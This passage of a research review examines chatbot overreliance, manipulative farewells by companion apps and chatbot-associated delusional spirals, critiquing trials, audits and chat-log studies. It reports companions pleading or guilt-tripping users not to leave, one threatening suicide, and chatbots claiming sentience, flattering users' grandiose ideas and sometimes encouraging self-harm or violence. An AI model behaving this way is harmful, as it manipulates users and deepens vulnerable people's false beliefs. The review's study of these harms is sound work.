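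The researchers also tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but none found any cases of compulsive return or of feeling no need to talk to others. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives, which makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exclusivity claims and wrongly flags 2% of other messages. In the test sets, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. In the full set of 12,726 messages, it would find about 14 of the 16 claims and raise about 254 false alarms, so about one alarm in 19 would be correct.

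### Which behaviours should count as overreliance?

Only four of the 14 behaviours closely match compulsion, exclusivity or lost autonomy: returning compulsively, claiming that only the AI understands, feeling no need to talk to others, and deferring to the AI on emotional judgements. Together they account for 109 of the 1,711 labels, about 6%. They appear in 13 to 24 transcripts (11% to 21% of the sample), depending on how much they overlap. The 63.2% figure is therefore not the share of users who rely on AI too much.

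Sharing details of one's private life should not count as a sign of overreliance. The taxonomy's example is someone who mentions having a hard time because their parents have been fighting. Anyone who wants useful advice about their parents has to say something like this. It shows emotional reliance at most, and telling a friend the same thing is usually healthy.

Feeling less alone is an even odder warning sign, because researchers running trials of companion chatbots hope to find it as a benefit. The taxonomy's definition limits it to cases where the AI fills a gap in human contact, but a single message rarely shows whether the AI filled an existing gap or created one.

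Some of the distress codes attribute the chatbot's failure to the user. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name, and he was angry that it wasn't listening. The coders recorded this as distress over the AI's role, but a better taxonomy would record that the chatbot ignored his feelings.

The harm list is also too broad. Its most common entry is "negative emotions", with 37 of 117 labels. One example is a woman who felt bad after a conversation made her realise she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, which is not a lasting setback and may have helped the relationship. The list also includes "dependency" and "attachment", which partly undoes the separation between the lists. Dependency was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence, but this overlap is little evidence of what dependence leads to.

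The researchers accept much of this. They describe the behaviours as possible risk indicators that matter mainly in combination, and they warn that labelling them can impose assumptions about how people ought to seek support. Sharing and companionship shouldn't count towards an overreliance total, but they may still be worth recording as context, since a log full of private disclosures makes a later exclusivity claim more informative.

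### The 2025 trial and the linked usage study

Transcripts can't show whether chatbots make people dependent. In the best-known attempt to find out, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups.

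The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The differences between groups were small. Compared with text, and adjusting for time spent, the engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 and the neutral voice by 0.07, on a five-point scale with a starting average of 1.45. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely (by 0.03) but slightly less dependent (by 0.06). The lower dependence does not fit the assumption that intimate conversation creates dependence.

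Most headlines came from a different result. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is only a correlation, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Use was also not very heavy. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

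The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one. The small overall fall in loneliness could have come from the season. The voice results depend on adjusting for time spent, which can distort the comparison because the voice itself affected that time. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% finished. The researchers also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, without anyone reading them. The researchers compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample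 of voice users, and 4,076 people from the two groups answered a survey.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small minority, much as in the donated transcripts. Most of the about 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered the classifiers, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users changed little over three months, though a few triggered the classifiers more often and a few less often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused those changes. The survey was also voluntary and appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had launched on phones.

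Because emotional use is so concentrated, a small average effect can't rule out serious trouble for a few people.

### Newer trials and year-long studies

A larger trial varied the chatbot's own behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for instance by showing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They could then add or subtract this pattern:

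new activity = original activity + λ × relationship pattern,

where λ ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

Models with a positive λ made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. These effects peaked at moderate warmth, and very warm models put people off. The warmer models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. However, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for most individuals to notice.

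Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. The warm models produced one extra case for every 23 people, an increase of about four percentage points. Kirk and colleagues report this as a "number needed to harm" of 23, but the "harm" is a pattern in people's ratings, which a person could show without losing anything.

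*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises another trial, which assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Studies that follow people for a year find small associations with harm. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who kept using chatbots intensively, for company or to confide in, reported lower well-being. The link ran mainly through spending less time with people in person, and these indirect effects were tiny, around 0.02 to 0.03 in standardised units. The same follow-up survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being, so the same pattern would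 appear whether chatbots drew users away from their friends or users lost friends for other reasons.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults from a 2024 experiment. Some had talked to an AI every day for five weeks about social and emotional matters. A year later, they showed no more problematic use than those who had carried on as normal, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Problematic use was rare in both groups, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale.

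People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or difficulties accounted for about three times as much of this link as frequency of use did (0.32 against 0.10). This supports the case against counting hours, but the comparison is somewhat skewed because the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. People who use AI for their feelings will therefore score higher on it almost by definition.

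Suh and colleagues used most of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, an 11-item questionnaire that Yu and colleagues adapted from measures of addiction to other technologies. The full scale includes items on preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others, failed attempts to cut down and irritability without access. Suh and colleagues left out the last two because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. Their problematic-use score therefore lacks two of the most direct signs of compulsion, and they warn against comparing it with scores from the full scale.

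### Is "AI addiction" a real condition?

The case for the term begins with users' own reports. On the Reddit forum r/ChatbotAddiction, people write about quitting, relapsing and quitting again, and Zhu and colleagues counted 153 posts on relapse, recovery and support across the two forums they studied. Familiar addiction criteria would let clinicians recognise such people and compare them with patients who can't stop gaming or gambling, and would give researchers a common measure, which the field needs.

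*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) proposes three forms of addiction: escapist role-play, companionship with a chatbot, and endless pursuit of information. It draws on internet gaming disorder, which the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 describes with nine criteria: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more to get the same satisfaction), loss of control, loss of other interests, continued use despite problems, deception, escapism, and damage to work or relationships. To qualify for the disorder, a person must meet at least five within 12 months. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) adapts the nine criteria into a questionnaire on generative AI but does not claim that a new disorder exists.

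Critics object that this can classify ordinary attachment as illness. Someone who has just fallen in love is preoccupied, wants more and more time with the other person, feels low when they are apart and neglects old hobbies. With a little escapism, that person meets five of the nine criteria. Of the 256 ways to meet five or more, 29 include neither loss of control nor damage to work or relationships. A questionnaire that only counts criteria could therefore diagnose a contented user whose life is going well. The label can also do harm, as Anderson and Wood found with Instagram users.

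In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances thinks it far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals, even though he likens free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples and calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". He suggests that clinicians simply ask patients about chatbots.

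His claim about lifelong dependence has little support so far. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the service. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 81% of those who finished the two-week break abstained completely. The trial probably missed some of the most dependent users, but most of these regular users could evidently stop. The drug comparison also fits badly with the finding that very warm chatbots produce less attachment than moderately warm ones.

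The best reply to the critics is to require impairment. Suh and colleagues cite critics who would not treat intensive ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning. By this standard, the translator isn't ill, however many hours she works with AI, and neither is the retired man who would miss his Replika. Someone who has tried four times to stop using AI, sleeps three hours a night and has lost a job over it has a serious problem, whatever clinicians call it.

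Impairment is harder to judge in people who already had little work or social life. A man with no job and no friends can't lose either to a chatbot, but it may still keep him from looking for them. Waiting for impairment also means acting late. A taxonomy can address this by treating compulsion or exclusivity as a risk factor when it first appears, and recording a harm only once the person has lost something. "Emotional overreliance" is a better name for the category than "AI addiction" because it describes a pattern without making a diagnosis. Reviewers can still quote users who call themselves addicted.

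### Evidence level

The evidence is strongest for attachment. Kirk and colleagues' trial is level 1 evidence that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship makes people more attached to it within a month. But attachment isn't a harm in itself, and the trial found no damage to health from the warmer models.

The link between sustained companion use and lower well-being is at level 2. The associations are small, and researchers have not yet established whether the companion use or the lower well-being came first.

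Harm from emotional overreliance itself is at level 3. Forum posts, relatives' accounts and a few donated transcripts show people who say they can't stop, or who have stopped making decisions for themselves. Nobody knows how common these cases are, or how many of these people would have struggled in the same way without a chatbot. A study could reach level 2 by asking regular users every few months whether they had tried and failed to cut down, then comparing changes in jobs, sleep and friendships between those who had and similar users who had not.

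## Emotional manipulation by the product

A chatbot's reply is emotionally manipulative if it plays on a feeling, such as guilt, pity or curiosity, to push the user away from a choice without giving a reason that would help them decide. Such manipulation may be one reason some people find a chatbot hard to leave. It differs from emotional overreliance, which is a pattern in the user's life rather than something the chatbot does.

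Suppose a woman tells a chatbot at midnight that she is going to bed. If it says that her job application is due at nine and one answer is still blank, that is persuasion, because she can check the reason and weigh it. If it says "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow goes better," that is warmth, and the choice remains hers. If it calls her the cleverest person it has ever talked to, that is flattery, which may distort her view of herself but doesn't keep her from bed. If it says "I'll be all alone if you go," that is manipulation, because it uses guilt to pressure her to stay.

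### Four tests for manipulation

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Work on AI draws on these accounts and mostly relies on four tests. These tests lead to different conclusions about this reply from a companion app to a user who said goodbye: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

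The intent test assumes that someone wants to change what another person thinks or does, and that they deliberately use improper means. The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account, which Werner (2024) discusses in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, includes intention in the definition of manipulation. With a chatbot, both assumptions may be false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can pick up manipulative language from human writing, or learn it because training rewards approval or time spent. A company might test two versions of a companion chatbot and keep the one with longer sessions, without anyone reading its farewell messages. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system has intent if its behaviour reflects some kind of planning towards an objective. But researchers don't agree on how to measure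 this, and outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's workings.

Another test counts influence as manipulative when it bypasses a person's reasoning instead of working through it. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but hardly any everyday tactics. A weaker version counts only hidden influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this view, and would use "coercion" for influence that people notice but don't accept. Neither label fits the plea well, because the user can see what it is for and can still close the app. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation.

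Under the exploitation test, a message is manipulative if it works only because of a weakness, such as loneliness or a reluctance to seem rude. The test doesn't require intent, and the plea fits it well. On its own, though, the test is too broad, because it would also cover a novelist who exploits her readers' curiosity by ending a chapter on a cliffhanger, which they welcome.

Finally, some accounts of manipulation consider who benefits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes influence that could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. This criterion also doesn't require intent, but a test based only on results would count honest advice that turned out badly and miss a manipulative plea that the user ignored. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by separating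 process harm, the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does.

For a taxonomy, the most useful definition combines exploitation of a feeling with pressure to change the user's choice. A tester can see in a transcript that the user made a choice and that the chatbot appealed to a feeling to change it without giving a good reason. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, and the outcome belongs under impact, so reviewers should record both separately.

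### Why taxonomies look for a human manipulator

A test such as AILuminate catches manipulation only when a user wants help manipulating someone else. Akpinar and colleagues note that monitoring for attacks involves an adversary, a clear criterion of success and an identifiable point of failure, and that psychological risk has none of these. When an AI companion manipulates its own user, the user has asked for nothing improper. A message such as "I'm heading off now" may trigger the manipulation, and a list of dangerous requests would not include it.

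The company that writes the tests for emotional manipulation may also profit from it. The company loses nothing when its chatbot refuses to help a fraudster, but it may lose revenue when its companion chatbot lets people leave without pressuring them to stay.

Even research devoted to manipulation tends to give the model a manipulative task. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. With that instruction, 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the goal. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people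 believed or did. The study did not test companionship or romance, where the company behind a product may have its own reason to keep people using it.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read replies to identify six tactics, then sorted the replies by tactic with almost perfect agreement.

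On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2% across all 1,200 replies. None of the farewells came from real users, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

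The most common tactic, found in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. "You're leaving already?" is a natural thing to say to someone who leaves after four messages, and many people wouldn't call it manipulation. If these replies weren't counted, the average rate of manipulative replies across the five apps would still be at least 24.6%.

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, they would encounter these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

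The commercial motive explains only part of the pattern. Chai shows advertisements and sells extras, as PolyBuzz does, but its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. On several of the apps, the companions are characters, many written by users, so some of the clinginess may come from the character's description. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the clinginess comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

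### Longer chats, and some resentment

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly blander in that experiment.

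| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

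Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The teaser about "one more thing" worked best and caused no more resentment than a neutral goodbye, so a company that watched only for complaints would miss the problem. People who saw the teaser stayed out of curiosity and did not expect to enjoy the conversation any more than others did. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

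Anger partly explained the extra messages people sent after the pleading replies, but guilt did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Some of what counted as extra engagement was therefore people trying to say goodbye again.

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×", but the ratio is this large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who leave for their own reasons might respond differently. Someone who has to catch a train might ignore a teaser, and someone who has used the same companion every night for a year might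 find a plea to stay much harder to resist.

### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have repeated the farewell audit on newer versions of the apps, but other researchers have found similar behaviour. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who was about to delete her app had second thoughts after the companion's farewell. When another woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself, which frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

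Chen and Hiniker conclude that such systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews show what the companions wrote, but not whether the companies designed them to write it. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. Other companions behaved better. When one participant said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion encouraged her, though it added that she would always have it.

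*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models on 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT conversations. One of its nine rules forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Violation rates across all nine rules ranged from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the test includes only messages that had already led older models to break a rule. Most of the test also judges only the first reply, so it would rarely cover how a model responds when a user says goodbye.

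### The EU's ban and its threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues stress, both bans apply only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

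The word "purposefully" brings back the problem of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was a draft, interprets the word as excluding systems that manipulate only incidentally. The final text keeps "purposefully" but also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever their objective. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer might argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

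De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques. They may be right about the technique, but an extra minute of chat and some irritation fall short of the significant harm the Act requires. The Act therefore probably leaves out small effects on very large numbers of people. If ten million users each stayed 82 seconds longer than they wanted to, they would lose 26 years in total, though the harm to each would be slight. There is still a good reason for the threshold, since without one regulators might have to rule on every chatbot that expresses regret when a user leaves.

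### Three hard cases

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants opened her old companion app after several years, and the companion wrote that it had missed her. This was almost certainly false, since a chatbot of this kind does nothing between conversations that could amount to missing someone. But she had already come back, so the message didn't push her away from any choice. Reviewers should record it as a claim to have emotions, which Akpinar and colleagues treat as a separate risk factor. Huang and colleagues would forbid such claims by default but let an informed adult ask for them, as in role-play. The same words become manipulative if the app sends them as a notification to someone who has said she wants a break. While another participant was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent her a message asking why she was with someone else.

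An assistant that ends every answer with another offer, such as "Shall I turn this into a shopping list?", may be tiresome, but the offer appeals to no particular feeling and the user can ignore it. Follow-up questions can also be valuable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions over the weeks, and describes this as a loss. But Chen and Hiniker describe constant follow-up questions from companions as "endless coaxing". Reviewers can settle many of these cases by checking whether the chatbot held something back. "There's one mistake almost everyone makes here, want to know what it is?" is manipulative if the mistake belonged in the answer, because it makes the user curious in order to get another message.

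The third case is a man who asks a running app to make him feel guilty whenever he skips a session. He knows what the app is doing and has agreed to it, so by Carroll and colleagues' account this is persuasion. But he has consented only to guilt about running, not to guilt about cancelling his subscription. He can also withdraw his consent at any time, even on a cold morning when he would rather stay in bed. The app could ask him in advance how to treat such mornings. The method may not work even with his consent. *Polite But Boring* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, warns that strong appeals to guilt can provoke resistance and make people give up.

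### How far the evidence goes

There is level 1 evidence that manipulative farewells prolong conversations by a minute or so, at least among paid participants. This effect on behaviour falls well short of psychological harm. The evidence of resentment is also experimental, but it comes from people who imagined using an app.

The evidence for lasting harm, such as lost sleep or a relationship that someone wanted to end and couldn't, is thin (level 3) and comes mainly from a few users' accounts. Companies could learn much more by switching off these replies for a random half of their users and asking all of them some months later about their sleep and their friends.

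The behaviour is easy to test for, since a tester only has to say goodbye a few hundred times and read the replies. Flourish's score of zero suggests that a company that fails the test can fix the problem without making its companion cold.

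## Distorted beliefs and delusions

A chatbot can distort what people believe even if it doesn't pressure them to keep talking. The distortion may be slight, as when someone comes to think too highly of a short story they wrote, or severe enough to need hospital treatment. Delusional spirals, in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief step by step, are at the severe end. News coverage has mostly been about spirals, but milder distortions probably affect far more people and need different tests.

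### From an inflated idea to a delusion

Bockting and colleagues cite research in which a sycophantic chatbot made users more confident in their own beliefs. If a chatbot tells a baker that her plan for a second shop could transform the trade, she may enjoy the compliment and still ask her accountant, but she may also become surer of the plan than the facts warrant. Reviewers should record a harm only if a lasting setback follows, such as a loan she can't repay.

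Health fears can grow even when every answer is accurate. A 30-year-old man feels a twinge in his chest and asks a chatbot whether it could be his heart. The chatbot correctly says this is unlikely. He feels better for an hour, then wonders whether he described the twinge properly, and asks again. Clinicians call this reassurance seeking and often see it in people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Because asking brings relief, he asks more often and never learns that the doubt would have faded by itself. A wife or a doctor would eventually notice the pattern or lose patience, but a chatbot will keep answering just as kindly.

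Direct evidence that people compulsively seek reassurance from chatbots is scarce. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Danish psychiatric notes describe a few patients who used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of OCD. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, written for clinicians, warns that chatbots may become a source of reassurance but calls the evidence preliminary. A single-turn test would miss the problem because each reply is good on its own. A multi-turn test could check whether the chatbot ever mentions the repetition. The chatbot shouldn't simply stop answering, because a user who has repeatedly asked for reassurance about his health may later have a heart attack.

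The belief that a chatbot is conscious is harder to classify, because nobody has settled what consciousness requires. It is also common. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. Most of them presumably function normally. The belief is at most a risk factor, and becomes more worrying when someone draws further conclusions from it, such as that the chatbot has chosen them for a mission.

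The American psychiatric manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's manual adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. A delusion therefore differs from a mistake mainly in how the person responds to evidence. For example, two men might each believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he has broken a famous code. When a mathematician shows them both the same error, one is embarrassed and drops the idea, while the other decides that the mathematician is part of a cover-up.

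Real cases are often less clear, because conviction comes in degrees, and so does a belief's influence on someone's life. A chatbot can also answer every objection, which may make an ordinary mistake look like a fixed belief until the conversations stop. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, recount the reported case of a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's homework. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he developed paranoia and insomnia. It would be hard to say when his mistake became a delusion. Morrin adds that some users report "spiritual awakening" experiences that can be destabilising, although clinicians don't recognise them as illness.

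### Why many clinicians object to "AI psychosis"

Psychosis usually means more than delusions, and can include hallucinations, disorganised speech and loss of motivation. Au Yeung and colleagues found that reports of chatbot-related cases mostly describe delusions and rarely hallucinations, and that some of those hallucinations occurred in people who had hardly slept. Calling these cases "psychosis" therefore overstates the symptoms, and adding "AI" suggests a cause that nobody has established.

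Au Yeung and colleagues give further reasons for caution about a new diagnostic label. Existing diagnoses may be adequate, since clinicians can note that chatbot use set off or prolonged the illness. A new label could turn anecdotes into an official syndrome too early and stigmatise users. It might also draw attention away from other harms, such as worsened eating disorders.

They also argue for recognition because a name helps clinicians notice a pattern, gives researchers shared criteria and puts pressure on companies. They compare it to gaming disorder, whose inclusion in the diagnostic manuals raised awareness of problem gaming. Patients have long had delusions about technology such as radios, but these cases may be new because AI can help a patient develop the delusion.

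Most of these benefits don't require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history" from patients, which any clinic could start doing immediately. Researchers can agree on what counts as a case without declaring it a separate illness. For a taxonomy, the clearest solution is to record the behaviour ("endorses or elaborates a delusional belief") separately from the impact ("a delusion begins or gets worse"). "AI-associated delusions" is a reasonable short name for the cases.

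### How a spiral might develop

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a sequence that begins with mundane use. In an invented example, a teacher named Ruth has slept badly since her divorce, which makes her vulnerable. While preparing a lesson on prime numbers, she mentions a pattern she noticed, and the chatbot agrees that it is remarkable. When she asks what it could mean, the chatbot names the pattern after her, connects it to encryption and drafts a letter to a university. Soon her sessions last until four in the morning, and she sleeps even less. When her sister calls the theory nonsense, Ruth stops phoning her. She is then isolated, and only the chatbot supports her theory. It bases its replies on her messages, which sound more certain every night.

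The loop is powerful if Ruth treats each agreement as fresh evidence. In terms of probability,

odds after *n* agreements = starting odds × *R*ⁿ,

where *R* is how many times likelier she thinks the chatbot is to agree if she is right than if she is wrong. Suppose she starts out 1% sure and *R* is 1.5. After ten agreements she is 37% sure, and after twenty she is 97% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, the correct value of *R* is 1, and she should still be 1% sure. Nobody reasons exactly like this, but the sum shows how a modest misunderstanding of chatbots can add up.

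Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain why people with psychosis may be at greater risk. They tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would mean a higher *R* in this sum. They are also more often isolated, so they have fewer people to check an idea with. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

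The steps differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Step | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | In hospital records, most affected patients had earlier mental health treatment | How they differ from vulnerable users who stay well |
| Sycophantic agreement | Tests and logs show the behaviour; experiments show that it raises users' confidence | Whether it can produce a delusion |
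| Elaboration | Chat logs and case reports contain many examples | Whether the belief would have grown anyway |
| Long sessions | Chatbots reply worse after long conversations | Whether long sessions make people ill, or illness makes sessions long |
| Isolation | Users and relatives describe it | Whether it came before or after the belief |

The evidence for the loop as a whole comes from simulated conversations. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 of them, with GPT-4o-mini playing both a worried employee and a chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told the chatbot which attitude to take, in some cases one that reinforced paranoia.

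### The chat logs of 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) made the closest study of real delusional spirals in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

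The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and reduced them to 28. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but codes about harm required a 9. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57, close to the raters' agreement with each other, which was 0.61.

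| What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm or refers the user to help | 56.4% of 69 cases of suicidal thoughts |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates self-harm | 9.9% of the same cases |
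| Chatbot encourages violence | 33.3% of 82 cases of violent thoughts |

One passage of the paper gives the last figure as 17%, but this seems to be a mistake, since 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. The paper also gives two totals for sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80% of chatbot messages. Both totals need careful interpretation because they include "reflective summaries", where the chatbot restates what the user has said. These make up 36.3% of its messages, and good counsellors use them too.

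Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied it was sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest such messages may encourage people to keep talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be the ones who bring up love and consciousness.

The study's biggest limitation is that it has no comparison group. Without logs from GPT-4o users who stayed well, nobody can tell whether a 37.5% rate of grandeur is unusual or typical for the model. The researchers also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so every remaining log showed some because of how the logs were selected. They had no diagnoses for the users, and they say their codes describe these cases but can't identify delusional conversations in general.

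### Do newer models do better than GPT-4o?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested other models on 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 of these users. At each user message, the tested model was given the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, which another language model graded.

The original replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, 86.2% of the time. When GPT-4o, which had written most of them, answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and a model that answers again won't repeat every mistake. Newer models should therefore be compared with 50.3%, because comparing them with 86.2% would exaggerate their progress. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, a large improvement. But newer models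 are not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%.

When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports one step in the proposed mechanism, but only as it concerns the chatbot's behavior.

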